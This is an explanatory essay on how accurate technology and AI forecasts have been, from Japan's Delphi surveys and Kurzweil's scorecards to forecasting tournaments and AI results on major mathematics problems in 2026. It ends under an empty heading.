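Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five Delphi surveys had been realised at least in part. The figure would be much lower if it counted only fully realised topics. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the five surveys just under twenty years after each one.

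| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28 percent | 36 percent | 36 percent |
| 1977 | 21 percent | 63 percent | 16 percent |
| 1982 | 20 percent | 51 percent | 29 percent |
| 1987 | 16 percent | 55 percent | 29 percent |
| 1992 | 10 percent | 58 percent | 32 percent |

The questions changed between surveys, so the fall from 28 to 10 percent doesn't show that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. The experts expected 24 percent of the topics in the first survey to happen soon, but fewer than 2 percent of those in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about scientific understanding and widespread use, and it is hard to say when either is complete.

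The institute repeated the assessment for surveys from the 1990s. Its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, including fifth-survey topics that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. It again puts the share at about 70 percent.

Nobody has compared the predicted years with the actual ones across these surveys. Yokoo explains that the judges often couldn't say exactly when a development had been realised. The surveys therefore provide evidence about whether developments happened, but almost none about when. The individual cases that Yokoo describes suggest that the timing was often poor. Every survey included a way to prevent cancer from spreading, and the experts always predicted it was 15 to 20 years away. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scottish researchers announced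 Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo blames the Delphi method's use of the median answer, which hides the answers of the few people who foresee a breakthrough.

The reasons for failure fit the theory that totals are easier to predict than any single way of reaching them. Technical problems were the most common reason, but in the fourth and fifth surveys, another technology had replaced the forecast one in around 30 percent of the failures. For example, the fifth survey forecast that an international network using ISDN, a digital telephone system, would connect almost every country by 2004. The internet came to connect almost every country instead.

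### From 14 percent to 76 percent

The table compares what each team accepted as a success.

| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, 11 or more years ahead (Tauri Group) | Happened within 30 percent of the horizon around the date | 14 percent |
| Six subjects, 10 or more years ahead (Open Philanthropy's study) | The same | 35 percent |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Happened by 2000 | About 45 percent |
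| Japan's first five Delphi surveys | At least partly realised by the time of scoring | About 70 percent |
| Military technology for 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76 percent |

Studies with stricter scoring rules report lower scores. That pattern alone doesn't prove that the rules are responsible, since the forecasts differ too. Japan's fifth survey provides better evidence because two rules can be applied to the same forecasts, assessed by the same judges. It scores 10 percent if only full realisation counts and 68 percent if partial realisation counts as well.

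Dates matter just as much. One of O'Hanlon's forecasts for 2020 was that a drone would carry a laser designator, a device that marks targets for guided weapons. The US Air Force fitted one to its Predator drone in 1999, the year in which Kott and Perconti say the forecast was made. Their rule counts the forecast as a success because the technology existed by 2020, but the 30 percent rule counts it as a failure because the technology arrived about 15 years before the earliest acceptable date.

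Scoring rules don't fully explain the differences in success rates. The first two rows use the same rule, yet their success rates are 14 and 35 percent. The second set's broader range of subjects doesn't explain the gap, since its technology forecasts alone succeeded 37 percent of the time. The remaining difference must come from which documents the analysts read and which forecasts they could check. In the later study, they could not verify 43 percent of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess.

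None of these percentages is the overall success rate of technology forecasting. The first two rows matter most to an investor who needs a product to arrive within a few years of a given date. The last two are more encouraging for a research director who only wants to know which fields will eventually produce something.

### Which findings survive the objections

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, concluded a year later that it is difficult to learn much from any of this work. He objected to the vagueness and missing probabilities in old forecasts, and added that the forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate and that in many cases nobody had planned to check their answers. He also found the random-guess baselines in both Tauri Group studies unconvincing. Without a good baseline, Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent could be impressive or poor.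 Someone would have had to ask other informed people in 1967 about the same hundred innovations to find out which.

His objection about causes is the most serious one for the comparison of methods. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. People extend trends when they have data and ask experts when they don't, so the choice of method is correlated with the difficulty of the question. A much larger sample, with dozens of documents for each method, would have the same problem. Trend analysis may well beat expert opinion, and the cost forecasts for energy technologies suggest that it does, but the scored documents add little evidence.

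Comparisons between subjects are more reliable within a single study, because the same judges apply the same rule to each subject. Four separate studies found that forecasts about computing and information were unusually accurate. Albright's figure for them was 80 percent. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but said their data couldn't explain why. Yokoo reports that information and communications technology had a high rate of full realisation, while energy and transport had low rates of realisation. Kott and Perconti split their 81 forecasts into 38 about gathering and handling information, which had an average mark of 0.87, and 43 about physical equipment such as guns, armour and vehicles, which averaged 0.65. They calculated that chance would produce such a difference less than 4 percent of the time, or less than half a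 percent of the time if half-right forecasts counted as successes.

The teams worked in two countries with different judges and different rules, so a quirk of one scoring system can't explain why the information forecasts did better. Those forecasts may still have been easier. Many of those on the military list describe a sensor or display that does slightly more than it did in the 1990s, while some of the physical forecasts call for a fuel-cell vehicle or a wearable exoskeleton that doubles as armour. This is close to Albright's own explanation, which is that computing forecasts were easier because most of them only required existing yearly improvements to continue.

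The advantage may also be due to the period the forecasts covered. All four teams scored forecasts for decades in which the cost of computing fell steadily, and no team has scored a large set of forecasts for a field whose main trend broke halfway through. Even in computing, a forecast of products that required 15 GHz processors by 2010 would have failed because processors did not reach that speed.

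## Predictions of named breakthroughs and products

A success rate for a whole document leaves out how each forecast went wrong. Readers can learn this from individual cases if someone kept the original wording and date. Some forecasters predicted the right event but got the date badly wrong. Others described something so unlike what eventually arrived that people still argue about whether the forecast came true.

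### Chess and Go

In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. He and Allen Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Programs of the time could barely play a complete game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost thirty years after Simon's deadline.

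Simon correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but he was wrong about the date and partly wrong about how it would play. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) quotes his claim that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition and insight. Simon expected programs to choose moves by rules of thumb, as people do, but Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second.

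Unlike Simon, forecasters by the 1980s had a long record of chess programs' ratings on the same scale as the human champion's. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) puts the programs' gain at about fifty points a year over four decades. To date the event that Simon had misdated, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended this trend to the human champion's level in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

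Experts were too pessimistic about computer Go. Soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that beating humans at Go might take a hundred years or more. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

Extrapolating a trend would have produced a better forecast here too. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Coulom's program beat a Japanese professional in March 2014 with a four-stone head start, so at that rate programs would have reached an even game in about 2018. One game is weak evidence, and the calculation is easier in hindsight, but it misses by two years, while Coulom missed by eight. The trend could not have been used to predict how programs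 would reach that level, since AlphaGo relied on neural networks that learned from human games and from playing against themselves.

### Fusion power

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades". In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. This fulfills Bhabha's prediction, 47 years late, only on a lenient reading, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid and most people wanted fusion as a source of electricity.

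Some predicted dates for fusion power depended on funding. A 1976 US government plan set 1990 as the date for a demonstration power plant if the country made the maximum effort, but projected that one might never be built at a steady level of spending. Spending later fell below even that level. People who cite the 1990 date as a failed forecast leave out the condition, although nobody knows whether maximum funding would have been enough.

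### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford said it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle working in a ride-hailing service in 2021. In 2022 Ford pulled out of Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, and Argo then shut down.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. Brooks has long thought the industry overhyped and he chose the list, so it may not be a fair sample. He also judges strictly, not counting a car as self-driving if people help it remotely.

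Whether Waymo, Google's sister company, has delivered driverless cars depends on that rule. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, with nobody at the wheel. But Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark signals sent requests for help faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also withdrew its cars from freeways twice in 2026, in May after several safety incidents and in November after California barred them.

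In 2017 people expected to own self-driving cars, but the cars arrived years late and only as taxis in parts of some cities.

Waymo also missed its own early targets. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. By May 2025 it had about 1,500 and was taking no more from Jaguar. Its half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, about a fourteenth of the planned number.

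Executives gain from announcing an early date whether or not they meet it. An early date attracts investors and engineers, may discourage rivals, and can help sell the current product. Missing the date does the company little harm by comparison, and by then it has usually announced a new one. Brooks writes that many Tesla buyers paid in advance for software because they expected their cars to earn money as driverless taxis. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year. Tesla began its Austin service in 2025 with about thirty cars and an employee in the front seat of each.

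Company promises are more reliable once the product works. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. By then it had already opened in three other cities.

### Four scores for Ray Kurzweil

Reviewers have scored Kurzweil's forecasts very differently. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). They rated a little over 40 percent as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as flatly false. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7 percent in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022).

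The four reviews cover different sets of forecasts, so leniency can't explain all of the difference. But Kurzweil gave himself twice the score that Armstrong's first volunteers gave him, though both were judging largely the same forecasts. His wording was vague enough to allow such different scores. For example, he had predicted that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A generous judge could pass this because people carried phones in their pockets, while a strict one would look for computers in items such as earrings.

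Kurzweil is famous for trusting exponential trends, yet one of his most clearly failed predictions for 2019 was a trend forecast. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second. A graphics card that cost about that much in 2019 was between 50 and 1,500 times slower, depending on what counts as a calculation. He was right that computing would keep getting cheaper, but he had assumed that the rate of improvement would increase.

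Reviewers have also disagreed about the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), by the consultancy Arb Research, checked predictions from their non-fiction. A little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's unambiguous predictions were right, as were about a third of Heinlein's. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, summarized it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). The three writers were often guessing casually, decades ahead, with nobody to hold them to their predictions. Karnofsky thought that getting nearly half right in those conditions was respectable, and that careful forecasters might do better.

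Luu thought that Arb's marks were too generous to vague or nearly obvious forecasts. He also asked whether anyone should act on such forecasters' predictions, which is a more demanding question than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky was answering critics who think long-range forecasting is hopeless. A success rate near half is enough to answer them, but not enough for someone choosing where to invest. Neither Luu nor Karnofsky had a baseline.

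Luu blamed the worst records more on methods than on bad luck. Several of the futurists he reviewed had applied one idea, such as exponential progress, to every subject. The people who did well knew a field in detail. He also praised the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won every public bet that had come due. Caplan mostly bets against dramatic change, which usually wins. In January 2023 he bet that no AI would earn top marks on most of his economics exams before 2029. By March GPT-4 had earned an A on one of them, and Caplan wrote that he expected to lose.

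### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks set a better example than most forecasters. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In his January 2026 scorecard he concludes that the predictions have held up well, though they were "a little too optimistic".

Brooks can be too optimistic and still score well because of how he worded his forecasts. For about four in five of the dates on his list, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year, or not before 2050. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event comes early. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of American sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, so he is right, but he would also have been right if he had said 2020. These forecasts were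 useful corrections to the companies' promises, but they are poor guides to when anything will happen.

The Brooks forecast that looks wrong is that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. He concedes that by the end of 2024, eight years ahead of his date, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Because people help the cars remotely, he puts the forecast in a separate category called "hemming and hawing". In his defence, he had written in January 2019 that "driverless" ruled out anyone operating the car remotely. But in 2026 he agreed to count services like Waymo's as driverless when judging another forecast, that fifty big cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He expects that forecast to be right under either definition.

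Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a hit, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. A strict judge would count this forecast as a miss, because language models are a form of deep learning, as Brooks's own account of how they work makes clear. His broader point holds up better. In 2019 he told a reader that hundreds of lines of AI research were under way and that one would probably succeed, but nobody could know which.

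Even Brooks's careful record contains an inconsistency. The 2019 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest date for a first, restricted driverless taxi service, but both 2026 versions give 2021, and a reader with only the later versions could not detect the change. It is probably a copying error, and it makes no difference under Brooks's strict definition.

### A story about 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario project AI 2027, posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that has become the best-known success in the field. According to AI 2027's website, the story correctly predicted models that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips, and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Jonny Spicer graded the story's first few years on the forum LessWrong in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) and found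 more right than wrong.

Kokotajlo could extend the trend in training costs, and several of his other successes follow from assuming that companies would keep building larger models and find uses for them. He did less well with particular events and with politics. He predicted that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in November 2022. He also expected the internet to split by 2026 into separate ideological territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, but it has not split to nearly that extent.

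Kokotajlo's 2021 story is hard to score because he attached no probabilities to most of its details and graders have to decide what counts as a single prediction. A grader who splits "chatbots become popular" into four claims gives him four hits instead of one. The story also became famous partly because it came true. Many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and few graders have gone back to check the ones who were wrong.

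### What the famous cases leave out

That selection favors both failures and successes. People repeat Hut's forecast of a hundred years for Go because it is funny, and Kurzweil's chess forecast because it is good publicity. A forecast that was eight years out, like Coulom's, is more typical but less quotable. Unpublished forecasts are also missing from the record. Brooks recalls that in 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly decided that he knew too little about it. His score therefore covers only the subjects on which he felt confident.

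Events that a forecaster made no prediction about are even harder to see. Brooks made no forecast about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in the eight years after he wrote his list. He volunteers this as his biggest surprise, but it doesn't count against his score.

A fairer test would start with a list of a period's most important developments, compiled for another purpose, and check how many of them earlier forecasters had named. None of the reviewers did this. Mathematics comes closer than most fields to allowing such a test, because mathematicians agree fairly well on which problems matter and write them down long before anyone solves them.

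### Mathematics in 2026

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996, an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a sixty-year-old question in algebra, though people could dispute whether it was important. The results of 2026 were clearly important.

The best-known open problems were the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Six of the seven were still open at the start of 2025. That January, 182 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 58 percent chance that another would be solved before 2028 (*Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*). In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

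That forecast looks good, but other people on the same site disagreed with it. In November 2025, on the page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 61 forecasters gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution and only a 25 percent chance that it would come by October 2028. Another 230 gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next problem.

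Forecasts for particular problems gave much later dates. On the same page, 21 forecasters gave December 2059 as the median date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave an 86 percent chance of no proof by 2028. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found working with the company's Claude models. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers.

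The 2059 forecast was 33 years too late. Forecasters moved their dates earlier as AI improved, but much too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that they still predicted 2035 a week before the announcement. Mathematicians were surprised too. In October, six weeks before the full proof, OpenAI had published a weaker, related result known as quasi-Riemann. Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought even this was "complete science fiction".

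In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* gave it a 3 percent chance. This was an excellent forecast, since the proof came from Anthropic, but it told people nothing useful. Each detail added to a forecasting question makes "no" a safer answer, but a correct "no" then reveals less about what is coming.

A forecast that AI would solve any one of a list of conjectures gave somewhat better warning. Traders in Manifold's market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 at 13 percent in December 2025 and had raised it to 29 percent by April. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, and so is the Jacobian conjecture, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge includes in its chronology of AI's mathematical results for that summer. But the market's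 rules require AI to have done more than 90 percent of the work, so a proof that a person found together with Claude might not count, even if everyone agreed that it settled the conjecture.

#### The yearly rate

A forecaster who distrusted these guesses might have used the historical rate instead. At the rate Bergal estimated from past conjectures, mathematicians would resolve about 0.3 of every 100 open problems in six months. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is about a hundred times the expected number, and more than the total from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so even a forecaster who expected every year to match the record would have predicted two for those six months.

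The list is much stronger evidence than the Riemann hypothesis alone, because its ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI could solve. It is also evidence against the suspicion that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

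The number of successes among OpenAI's October results depends partly on the scoring rule. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Counting only full solutions leaves about 234, which is still a very large number for one day. This reduction is smaller than the one strict scoring produced in Japan's Delphi surveys.

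Both the named forecasts and the yearly rate drew on the history of people doing mathematics. For a century this was the right thing to extend. It failed because a new kind of solver arrived, and the count of solved problems gave no sign of that until it had happened. The better clue was in a different trend. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, which tests AI on research mathematics, noted that high-school problems were still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 it was solving problems meant for top experts. Epoch AI concluded that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had. (A few minor ones had already fallen by then, so this was not a bold claim.)

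Forecasters could use that trend to anticipate progress on open problems in general, but not to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In chess, they could compare the programs' ratings with the champion's to see how far the programs still had to improve. They had no such measure for the Riemann hypothesis, because without a proof nobody knew how hard it would be to prove.

Before the proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in *Scientific American*'s *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". It is too early to score that prediction. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

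### P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. The question was still open in early December 2026. A year earlier, the median forecast of the 21 Metaculus forecasters was that it would be resolved in September 2072.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic statement that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Aaronson wrote a blog post about the proof the next night. In a post that week, he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

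Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year so far in their field. But in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he stood by an old prediction about P versus NP: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." He sees no good approach to that problem, even after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, a warm-up to it.

Aaronson and Fortnow agree about the mathematics but disagree about how relevant the recent wave of solutions is to this problem. Aaronson's side has the better recent record, since people who treated a famous problem as decades away have just been wrong many times in a row. Fortnow can reply that 68 of djbinder's top 100 problems are still open. Those solved first were probably the ones that suited current AI systems, so the success rate on the rest should be lower unless the systems improve faster than the remaining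 problems get harder. Neither forecast can get a Brier score as it stands, because "not far" has no date and nobody yet knows the date implied by "in my lifetime".

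## Tournaments and surveys on AI progress

Tournament organisers require forecasters to give a date or a probability, which nobody required of Aaronson and Fortnow in their blog posts. The organisers also say in advance how they will decide each answer. They ask the same people about both quantities and events, which allows a fairer comparison than the old forecasting documents did.

### Tetlock on experts and long horizons

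In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts he could score. Over two decades, 284 experts on politics and economics gave him about 28,000 probabilities, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They typically estimated how likely something such as a country's growth rate was to rise, fall or stay about the same. They did only slightly better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that assumed recent changes would continue. When they forecast about five years ahead, their accuracy was close to chance.

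From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with shorter horizons, mostly under a year. Tetlock's team found that some people stayed accurate from one year to the next, and called them superforecasters. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the horizon on subjects where specialists had no advantage. These results are a little more hopeful than Tetlock's earlier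 work, but "no change" is usually the right answer to such questions, which is rarely true of questions about AI.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best known were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system.

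Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark in June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. Their forecast for 2025 was only slightly higher than that, at 52 percent, and Steinhardt had thought it surprisingly bold because the best score when they made it was about 7 percent.

Steinhardt then made forecasts of his own. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he scored the forecasts for June 2023, when the best results were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, close to what he had expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters did worst. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two techniques that existed when they made it would already have given 74.2 percent.

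A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), takes these results to mean that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. But Steinhardt notes that the poor expert forecasts he had in mind from the first year came from hallway conversations, while those from the second were formal predictions with some money at stake. The experts may have been more careful in the second year without being better informed.

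Small differences in the rules could also have changed the result. By August 2023, GPT-4 had reached 84.3 percent on MATH with a tool that let it run code. Steinhardt's contest excluded calculators, so this wouldn't have counted, but one of his readers found no such restriction in the text of the Metaculus question.

#### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The organisers wanted to see whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction could persuade each other, but they also asked many short-range questions. By 2025, they knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each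 group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU score | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Both groups did worst on the only event in the table, though the figures aren't strictly comparable across questions, because even good forecasters who spread their probability over several ranges of scores will put a fairly low probability on each. The comparison between the groups is more reliable. The domain experts put at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters on each of these outcomes. Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

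Participants were also too cautious about money. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' answers implied that the most expensive training run would cost about $35 million, with growth of 6 to 11 percent a year. The experts' figures were $60 million and 6 to 20 percent. Epoch AI was assuming growth of 34 to 91 percent. Even at 11 percent a year, $35 million takes ten years to become $100 million, but in April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. (He may have been counting more than computing power.)

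The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. So they weren't cautious about technology in general, and assuming that superforecasters underestimate progress would have made these forecasts worse.

#### The 2025 survey

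Just before 2025 began, the website AI Digest launched a survey asking people to forecast the year's AI progress, and 421 responded. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their forecasts on five benchmarks. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for research mathematics (FrontierMath) and machine learning engineering (RE-Bench), but 20 points too low for cybersecurity (Cybench). Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

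They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

The table gives the errors for quantities. The benchmark forecasts for 2022 and 2023 are from Hypermind, and those for 2025 are from the AI Digest survey. The climate figures are the superforecasters' medians from the Persuasion Tournament.

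| Quantity | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| Video recognition, 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
| Altered images, 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |
| MMLU, 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 14 points too low |
| RE-Bench, 2025 (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
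| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench, 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47 percent too low |
| Americans most worried about technology, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | About 3 times too high |
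| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | 40 percent too low |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | 32 times too high |

Eight of the ten benchmark forecasts were too low. The two that were too high missed by 4 and 7 points, while four of the low ones missed by more than 12.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could score 69 of them by June 2023. He mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, a month before Steinhardt's first contest, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for that bias would have made forecasts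 on MATH even less accurate.

#### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys several hundred AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Few of its questions have reached their resolution dates. In April 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. At an 80 percent success rate, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters.

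On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise that forecasters had expected over eight months took place in under three weeks.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win gold was 2035, and domain experts' was 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

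In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI, looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with trends showing large changes in advance. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more.

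Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should double an observer's odds on his view of AI over Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which would have barely changed those odds. Both thought gold unlikely, and both would have had a better Brier score by saying 50 percent.

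Christiano had also given an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem on the exam. Under his rule for choosing it, that was problem 6 in 2025, which both systems failed to solve. How AI reached gold doesn't settle the argument about jumps either. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in July 2024, one short of gold, so by then the result was foreseeable, but in 2021 there was no comparable run of scores to extend.

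### Other AI events

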